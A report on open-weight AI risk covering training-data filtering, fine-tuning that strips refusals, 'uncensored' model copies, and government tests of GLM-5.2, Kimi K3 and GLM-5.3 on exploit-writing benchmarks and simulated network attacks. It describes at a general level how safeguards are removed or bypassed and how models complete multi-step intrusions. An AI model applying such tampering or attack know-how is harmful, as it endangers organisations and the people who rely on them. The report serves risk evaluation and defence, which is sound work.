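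### Keeping the knowledge out

OpenAI measured how dangerous a model could become. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dangerous material from a model's training data to try to make the model harder to alter. They came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

Deep Ignorance trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats. The strongest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. A more precise version sent the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

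Deep Ignorance measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version without answer choices. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. They matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge.

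The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology text for about 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this training much better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier defences. Even training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A company could therefore adapt a filtered model for harmless work with less risk of accidentally weakening its protections.

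### What filtering cannot do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. In Deep Ignorance, filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who retrained the model and also supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not need much help from the model. That is true of a simple fact, but less so of a long project in which the model has to combine many sources.

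The amount of retraining was also modest. At $3 an hour per processor, 17 hours on two processors would cost about $100. The attacker OpenAI imagined could spend seven figures, at least 10,000 times as much, although a larger model would cost more to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would add little to an attacker's costs. They think good data is the more serious obstacle, because WMDP's makers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That cost might stop a lone amateur, but a seven-figure budget would cover it.

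The models were small and deliberately undertrained. The researchers stopped training them once they passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test and did not turn them into chatbots or agents. Larger models may learn dangerous subjects from the few documents that a filter misses, or work out missing knowledge from harmless science. The tests were also multiple-choice rather than practical. The researchers published their code and models, so other people can try stronger attacks.

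OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that the results of filtering depend on how it is done. Besides filtering out hazardous material, OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets used to train the model. The model still did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Half of a large collection may be enough to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter was meant to remove the subject altogether.

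Filtering also appears to work better on technical knowledge than on behaviour. A model needs many precise facts to help with virology, but it can be rude or agree to a harmful request without special knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can remove dangerous hacking knowledge without losing the skills defenders need.

### Tests of tampering since 2025

Research on tampering has used inconsistent tests. Casper and colleagues report that developers of new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack those defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Developers tend to try fewer attacks on their own work, which is a strong reason to have others test it.

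*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied it to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. It tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each. It counted an attack only if the altered model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test.

Every model failed against at least one kind of tampering. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, each model's worst score was above 0.74. The main tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters, and further tests used models of 32 and 70 billion. Hossain and colleagues focused on refusals rather than missing knowledge, so their results do not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The results suggest that evaluators should treat an open-weight model's refusals as temporary.

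Work on filtering has been more encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn from the little data that gets through, and the paper calls for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. *DETER* (2026) explores whether developers could use the dangerous data during training to suppress knowledge of the subject, instead of discarding it.

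Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences, excludes viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) noted in October that nobody had yet established how well filtering withstands retraining in such models.

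### Missing results from public bodies

No government body appears to have published test results for an altered version of a leading open-weight model, though government bodies may have run such tests privately. The UK AI Security Institute recommends these tests and helped to produce *Deep Ignorance*, but that study used small models made for research. No title in the institute's series of posts on safeguards and red-teaming, up to 23 November 2026, mentions such a test on a leading model.

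The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) assessed Moonshot AI's model before the company published its weights. Testing that early was useful for warning people, but it could not show how others would alter the model after downloading it.

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten heavily downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, each from a different developer. Six developers said they had selected training data for safety to some degree, but none mentioned training their models to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported tests of an altered model. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them, but a buyer has no way of knowing.

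In a small pilot described in *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, put harmful requests to 27 models. Two of them, whose safeguards had been removed, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. The pilot shows how readily altered models comply, but two models are too few to show how often alteration also damages their abilities.

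### Cost and the risk of publishing

Testing alterations thoroughly takes a lot of resources. *TamperBench* uses nine kinds of tampering with 40 settings for each, which requires about 360 attempts per model. That is manageable for a small model but hardly for one with hundreds of billions of parameters. CAISI took 22 days to produce its assessment of GLM-5.2 without altering the model.

A public body could learn a lot at much lower cost by removing the refusals from one copy of a model, giving it web search and repeating the biology tests. Those two changes produced most of the improvement in gpt-oss. The public body might not have to alter the model itself, because altered copies of popular models are often available to download. *Guardrails Under Test* estimates that a competent team could find out within weeks whether a leading model's safeguards can be removed. Measuring the most that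 a skilled attacker could achieve would take longer and require specialists in biology or hacking.

The evaluator would also have to decide what to publish. A detailed account of the training could help an attacker, and a ranking of altered models could show criminals which one to download. OpenAI published scores but withheld the altered model and the details of its training. Governments could do the same, and could warn the developer before publishing anything. Readers would be less able to check the results, though a second institute could repeat the test in private.

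Keeping quiet about how refusals can be removed would achieve little, because people already know that they can do it, and many do so openly. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a copy that an evaluator has trained to be as dangerous as possible, because a thief could use it without repeating any of the work. An evaluator should keep such a copy on secure machines and delete it after the tests.

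### Should only added risk count?

OpenAI judged gpt-oss largely by its added risk: how much more harm people could do with it than with the tools they already had. If criminals can already download a model that is about as capable, another release adds little risk. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but did not substantially advance them.

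That comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the risk from other open-weight models. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the rival models, which might also have improved with retraining. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this, and it supports their conclusion that the added risk was small.

In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of its closed model o3 that had no refusals, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. But the public o3 still refuses harmful requests, and its users risk an account ban, so the comparison may understate what an altered copy of gpt-oss adds.

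Tech Against Terrorism also tested the argument that the information is already on the internet, by comparing the models' answers with what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about explosives or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that went beyond those sources. One answer is a low threshold, but the result shows that a search engine is not always an adequate substitute for the models.

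The more serious problem is that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each score three points higher than the last, none looks alarming, but together they add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn about this and recommend also considering the total risk.

A developer deciding whether to release a model can sensibly focus on the added risk, because the decision affects only what the release adds. Governments also need to know the total risk, because hospitals and network operators have to defend against everything criminals can use. Both measurements require testing the altered model. A fair estimate of added risk requires more testing, because the evaluator has to alter the older models too.

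### Altered copies on sharing sites

Most altered models are made for harmless purposes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads from Hugging Face were of fine-tuned models, 16% were of models with further general training and 4% were of compressed versions. But even retraining for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals, so a government assessment of the original may not apply to the version a company installs.

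Estimates of how many models have been deliberately "uncensored" vary with the counting method. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or fewer than 2%. The site had flagged only 16.5% of the uncensored models as breaking its content policy.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original alterations published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, compressed so that other people could run them more easily. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results and because they count pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights. The number of originals published rose from about 89 a month to about 338 a month after a tool that automated the process appeared in late 2025.

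Altered models are difficult to remove. If Hugging Face deletes one, copies often remain under other accounts and on other sites. The EU's AI Act has rules for some of those who modify models, but no public body appears to regularly test a sample of the modified models.

Casper and colleagues list evaluating thousands of models as one of 16 open problems in managing open-weight risk. Methods for tracing a model's ancestry might let evaluators group copies of the same original instead of testing each one. For now, tracing every model on a large site would take millions of comparisons, and models merged from several others are especially hard to trace.

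A public body could start by testing a random sample of altered models. If it tested 100 and half complied with dangerous requests, the true share would probably be between 40% and 60%. It could also test the most downloaded copies separately, since a random sample would consist mostly of models that few people use. Many altered models are small enough to run cheaply. Of those that 10a Labs found, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Sampling would miss copies that people alter but don't share, and the most capable attackers have little reason to share theirs.

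## British and American hacking tests of open-weight models in July 2026

In 2025, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to hack, but it still scored zero on five cyber ranges without hints. In July 2026, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. That result comes from one of three assessments of hacking ability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published, separately or together, within about a week. The gpt-oss and Kimi K3 tests used different networks, so the results don't show exactly how much open-weight models improved.

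### AISI's 70 short tasks

AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, but it had never published its own comparison of open-weight and closed models. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. Part of the comparison consists of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption.

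| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little experience of cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with one to three years' experience | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with three to ten years' experience | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than ten years' experience | 8 |

AISI gives each model five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and compares the average success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4 Pro, released in April, did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

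GLM-5.2 matched the February models at all four levels. The expert-level match is weak evidence because that level has only eight tasks, so a single task changes the score by 12.5 percentage points. The overall result is more solid because AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

### A simulated attack on a company

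A model that can do the short tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. AISI tests whether models can do so on cyber ranges built by experts. The best documented range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four subnetworks and an attack path of 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. This involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving from one machine to another and working out how unfamiliar programs function, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model works in a simple agent scaffold with Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools.

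AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the leaders at hacking even at its release.

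AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of its plan during a long job. In the second case, a better scaffold or a little human help might be enough for the model to continue.

### How far behind, and behind which model

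AISI concluded that open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, its internal tests had shown a lag of six to ten months.

Both ends of the newer estimate come from GLM-5.2, which lagged the leading models by four months on the short tasks and seven on the cyber ranges. V4 Pro's five-month lag on the short tasks falls within that estimate, but its lag on the cyber range The Last Ones must be longer than seven months, because it did worse there than a seven-month-old model that was itself behind the leaders.

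CAISI estimated V4 Pro's lag at eight months, using a measure that covers science, mathematics and reasoning as well as hacking. AISI's estimate was five months. The choice of comparison model explains the difference better than an unusual strength in hacking would, since hacking was one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects in CAISI's tests. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), V4 Pro's score on AISI's short tasks falls between those of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Counting from Opus 4.5 gives five months, and counting from GPT-5, the model CAISI found most similar, gives eight. The two bodies may have put V4 Pro at much the same level and then counted from different models.

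Task difficulty could matter too. AISI's two easier levels make up 43 of its 70 tasks, and strong models may score alike on those. CAISI's main hacking test for V4 Pro had 285 difficult challenges.

The evidence that the gap has narrowed is weaker than the evidence for its current size. The new estimate rests on two models, AISI did not publish the older tests in detail, and the two ranges overlap. AISI may also have overestimated the current lag. It made no special effort to elicit the open-weight models' best performance, such as by looking for the settings that suited them best, and it thinks this slightly understated what they can do. It also did not run them through their developers' own services, and faulty hosting has lowered the scores of open-weight models in other tests.

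A lag in months does not show how far ahead the newest closed models are. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict when open-weight models will match the later ones. If that takes longer than the headline figure of seven months, defenders will have more time to prepare.

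### What an attack costs

AISI compared costs using the developers' advertised prices. The second row covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | $46 | About $85 | $1.19 | About $85 |
| One short task | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |

V4 Pro's range run works out at about one cent per million tokens, presumably because an agent mostly rereads its own earlier work, and DeepSeek charges very little for that.

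One range run with Opus 4.5 costs about as much as 70 with V4 Pro. The extra runs help only if V4 Pro has some chance of succeeding, and on The Last Ones it might get stuck at much the same step every time. Cheap attempts are more useful on a short task that the model sometimes solves.

### How ExploitBench works

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability partly with ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark it had also used to check for refusals. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. V8 is a hard target, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a complete attack using one of these flaws.

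ExploitBench gives the model the vulnerable version of V8, a short description of the flaw, and the patch that fixed it. It therefore tests whether a model can exploit known flaws rather than discover unknown ones. Criminals are in the same position when they study a security update to attack people who haven't installed it.

Many earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success, although crashing a browser is much easier than taking control of it. ExploitBench instead awards up to 16 flags in five stages:

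| Stage | Flags | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flaw | 2 | Make V8 run the faulty code |
| Trigger it | 3 | Make the vulnerable version fail in a way that the fixed version does not |
| Gain limited control | 4 | Read and change memory inside V8's sandbox, an enclosed area meant to contain attacks |
| Get past the sandbox | 5 | Find, read and change memory elsewhere in the program |
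| Take over | 2 | Redirect the program, then run code of the attacker's choice |

A program checks each flag, so the model can't pass by merely claiming success. To test whether an attack can read memory, for example, the program puts a random number in memory and checks whether the attack returns it. The model has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one action. Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time or money because providers differ so much in speed and price.

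In benchmark tests in May 2026, eight publicly available models could routinely reach the flaws and cause crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 took over the target, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran code of its choice for 18 of the 41 flaws.

All of this material is public, including the patches and the records of the public models' attempts, so later models may have trained on it.

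### GLM-5.2's results

CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench and reported the percentage of available flags each model captured. For CTF-Archive-Diamond, a test of 285 difficult challenges, it reported the percentage solved.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

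If all 16 flags applied to every flaw, GLM-5.2's score would be about three and a half flags per flaw. That is roughly enough to reach a flaw and start to trigger it, but far from enough to take over a browser.

CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. They used different tasks, so their agreement makes a lag of about four months more credible.

A model's ranking can also depend on the benchmark. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but lost to it by about five on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

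The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published six days after the GLM-5.2 report, gives GLM-5.2 a different ExploitBench score of 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* lists the new score as 24.4%. CAISI gave the earlier score a margin of error of 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the three-point difference.

Neither publication explains the difference. CAISI got the 21.4% by pooling the flags from all 41 flaws and switching on a setting called AutoNudge. The joint assessment doesn't describe its method in comparable detail. The two bodies may have run the model again with different software or settings, or they may have calculated the percentage differently, for example by scoring each flaw separately and averaging the results. Kimi K3's score is best compared with the 24%, because both come from the same assessment. Using the 21.4% would widen Kimi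 K3's lead from eight points to almost 11.

### Kimi K3 before the release of its weights

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, while the model was still available only as a hosted service.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice for any of the 41 flaws, while the American models did so for 20 on average. This difference is more informative than the overall scores, because running code counts for only one of the 16 flags but matters most to an attacker. Zero successes in 41 is fairly strong evidence of a real limit, because a model with a success rate above about 7% would probably have succeeded at least once.

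On the 32-step range The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range. The best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

One success in ten attempts could reflect a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate can be enough for a patient attacker. At 10%, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success, although a real company might notice the early failures and shut the attacker out.

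Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. As in CAISI's other ability tests, the American models ran without their system-level safeguards.

### How hosting limited the tests

The two bodies ran only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 and attribute this to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", without giving details. CAISI had run GLM-5.2 on its own servers but could not do the same with Kimi K3 because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The two bodies may have relied heavily on ExploitBench because its tasks are public, so they had no private questions to protect.

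Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for other models combine several benchmarks. All the estimates use a statistical method called item response theory, and Kimi K3's has a wider margin of error because it is based on fewer results.

The true uncertainty is probably wider than the margin, which reflects chance variation across 41 similar tasks but not the possibility that Kimi K3 is much better or worse at other kinds of hacking. For example, if the two bodies had judged GPT-5.5 by ExploitBench alone, they would have placed it well below Mythos Preview and missed its lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The range result gives some support to Kimi K3's ranking, since the model also placed between GLM-5.2 and the American models there.

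Governments can run early tests like this whenever a developer offers a model as a service before publishing its weights. But Kimi K3's assessment came out only four days before the weights were due to be released, which left defenders little time to act on it.

### The fuller test that did not appear

AISI had said it intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were public. Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The two bodies updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but it remains preliminary and based on a limited selection of tests.

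Neither body seems to have followed up with a fuller assessment of Kimi K3. The next open-weight model on NIST's list is GLM-5.3. In September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note. AISI moved on to Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released that model in October and published its weights in November.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June. AISI used three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Martin (2026) reports the scores for individual ranges in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. On Doing Life, a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of that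 network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Neither completed Zero Energy, the hardest range, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had done so.

Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts and the other model in two of ten, which is no evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. With so few attempts, AISI could also have missed a fairly large difference in either direction. Taken at face value, the result means that an open-weight developer matched a June model four months later, or five months counting from the publication of the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

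The missing test of Kimi K3 matters less now that a stronger successor is available to download. But AISI based its July estimate mainly on its short tasks, and the December comparison used only ranges. Without Kimi K3's score on the 70 tasks, it is harder to tell whether the gap on those tasks has continued to narrow.

### From simulated networks to real ones

The two bodies concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They limited their conclusion to this because The Last Ones is easier than a real network in several ways.

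The test network has no defensive software, and nobody monitors it. AISI doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, so a model can freely scan every machine and guess passwords. In a well-run company, the same behaviour might lock an account or alert the security staff within minutes. The designers also made sure that a path to the database exists, while a real network may have no path that the model could find. The model starts inside the network, so the test doesn't measure whether it could break in.

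Other features of the test may understate the danger. The model works alone, but a criminal could help it past a difficult step. AISI also stops each run at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. Criminals can also choose their targets. A model that would fail against most companies is still useful to someone who can try hundreds and needs only a few with old software and nobody watching for attacks.

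The December ranges are a better guide to networks with basic protection. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, Doing Life, has real-time antivirus software on every machine and disables weaker login methods. Kimi K3.1 Pro still succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI put the cost of a successful attack at about $42. For a small organisation that relies on antivirus software and standard settings, this result is more worrying than Kimi K3's single success in July.

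Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* notes that the new ranges still lack active defenders, cloud services and penalties for triggering alerts. AISI cautions that a model that succeeds on them may not be able to break into a well-defended network. The results are therefore good evidence of how a model would perform against a small firm with no security staff, but weak evidence of how it would perform against a bank that monitors its network around the clock.

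AISI also needs harder ranges to tell the best models apart. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that in May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI had already warned that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the most capable models.

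Putting human defenders on a range for every run would be expensive. It would be cheaper to start by installing ordinary monitoring software, letting the model run without interference, and recording how far it gets before it sets off the first alarm. A model that reached step 17 unnoticed would be much more dangerous to a real company than one that set off an alarm at step 2.

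## GLM-5.3: assessments by four organisations

By the end of October 2026, four outside organisations had published assessments of Z.ai's GLM-5.3: CAISI, Anthropic, the security company Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Three of them used ExploitBench, the exploit-writing benchmark that CAISI had already run on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Z.ai had also published its own ExploitBench score, so this is a rare chance to see how closely separate evaluators agree about one open-weight model.

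### Two weeks between launch and download

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights, promising to publish them in about two weeks, once it had finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. According to NIST, the weights were released two weeks after the launch, which would be about 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, Reuters reported.

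Z.ai chose who tested the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Before the launch, Z.ai had already worked with Tsinghua University, Nankai University and six security firms, including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Together they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 of these as medium to high risk, but Axios reports that over 1,000 were critical or high-risk, so it is unclear how many were serious.

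That work was useful to defenders, but it mostly tested what the model can do. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists results on 16 benchmarks, all of which measure ability. It gives no figures for how often the model refuses harmful requests or how robust those refusals are.

Z.ai told Reuters that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the weights. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, which it can do on its own service but not on other people's computers. Z.ai acknowledged this limitation at the launch, according to Axios.

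### No Chinese government test on record

Neither the model card nor the launch coverage by Reuters, Axios and ChinaTechNews mentions a test by a Chinese government body. Tsinghua and Nankai are public universities, but they took part as Z.ai's partners and had no reported power to delay the release. A Chinese agency may have examined the model privately, but if so, buyers and foreign governments have no results to read.

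AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, calling for stronger checks and more safety testing in China's AI industry. Su also described the leading Chinese laboratories as tightly governed and expected them to make corrections.

### Four assessments in nine weeks

All four outside assessments came out after the weights.

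| Published | Organisation | Main question | Main result | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | CAISI (US government) | How well does the model hack, compared with the best American models? | About four months behind | Apparently refusals, hijacking and biology |
| 29 September | Anthropic (a competitor) | Can it build complete attacks, and do its safeguards hold? | 50 complete attacks in 410 attempts; safeguards bypassed in 64–100% of simulated tests | Apparently hijacking and dangerous biology |
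| By 29 October | Irregular (a commercial evaluator) | Can it carry out long attacks, and does it obey restrictions? | 3 of 13 attack scenarios completed at least once | Apparently attempts to bypass safeguards |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japanese government) | How much better than GLM-5.2 is it at writing attack code? | 8.34 points out of 16, up from 3.37 | Refusals, unknown flaws and complete browsers |

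CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about 20 days after the weights came out, and the Japanese institute published its own about nine weeks after. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that people had posted modified versions of the model within days of the release.

Assessments can go out of date quickly, as the Japanese institute's earlier work shows. On 2 October it published a comparison of GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and concluded that advanced attack-writing ability had so far spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. This was a fair description of GLM-5.2, but anyone could already download GLM-5.3, which CAISI had described two weeks earlier as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The institute then repeated its tests on GLM-5.3.

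### The same benchmark, counted differently

Z.ai's most widely reported score came from CyberGym, a test of 1,507 tasks in which the model has to find and confirm flaws in software. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. The difference is about ten tasks in a single run, so it is not evidence that GLM-5.3 is better.

GLM-5.3 was clearly behind on ExploitBench. The figures below look inconsistent at first because the evaluators counted different things.

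| Evaluator | What it counted | Attempts at each of 41 flaws | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Share of available flags | Results combined over three "revisions" | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | Share of available flags | Best of three | 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| Japanese institute | Share of available flags | One | 52.1% | Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
| Anthropic | Complete attacks only | Ten | 12.2% | Mythos Preview: 13.7% |

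Most of the gap between CAISI's 61.1% and the Japanese institute's 52.1% probably arises because CAISI gave the model three tries at each flaw and the institute gave it one. Z.ai, the developer, reported a score between the two, so it doesn't seem to have exaggerated on this benchmark, despite having an obvious reason to.

Anthropic's figure is much lower because Anthropic gave no credit for partial progress. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site, reports that in the Japanese tests GLM-5.3 ran code of its choice for seven of the 41 flaws. At Anthropic's success rate of 12.2%, the expected number is five, and a difference of two could easily be chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might benefit from making open-weight models look dangerous, but a government body got much the same result.

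Results on ExploitGym, another test of attack-writing, are harder to compare. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 105 of 869 tasks (12%) within two hours and 130 (15%) within six. CAISI reported a score of 9.4% for GLM-5.3, against 44.4% for the best American model. CAISI may have used different time limits or a different selection of tasks.

How much a model can write within Z.ai's time limits also depends on its speed. Z.ai assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 could write up to 828,000 tokens in two hours and Kimi K3 up to 288,000. This is a sensible way to measure what a customer gets from a hosted service in a limited time, but it is less informative about a self-hosted copy, whose speed depends on the owner's hardware.

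### How a faulty setup hid the model's ability

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16 and looked far worse than GLM-5.2, which had scored 2.80.

The institute read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack code it wrote in those tasks received no credit. The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of its turns. The institute then changed three settings in the software that connects the model to the test: whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model, whether it kept newly received reasoning in the record, and whether it explicitly switched on the reasoning mode.

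GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 points, almost 14 times the first result. With the same changes, GLM-5.2 improved only from 2.80 to 3.37. The original setup had therefore worked tolerably for GLM-5.2 but failed almost completely for GLM-5.3. The institute changed all three settings together, so it can't tell which one mattered most.

The error was easy to suspect because Z.ai had published a much higher score and others had warned about the model's hacking ability. The first evaluator to test a less famous model has no such warning and could publish a falsely reassuring result. Reproducing some of the developer's scores first, as CAISI does, would help catch such errors.

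The institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings. Its score of 32.6% for that model is lower than the 38.1% that CAISI measured in July, so the Japanese comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 probably does rank higher, since its score is well above both figures.

### Four months behind, or seven

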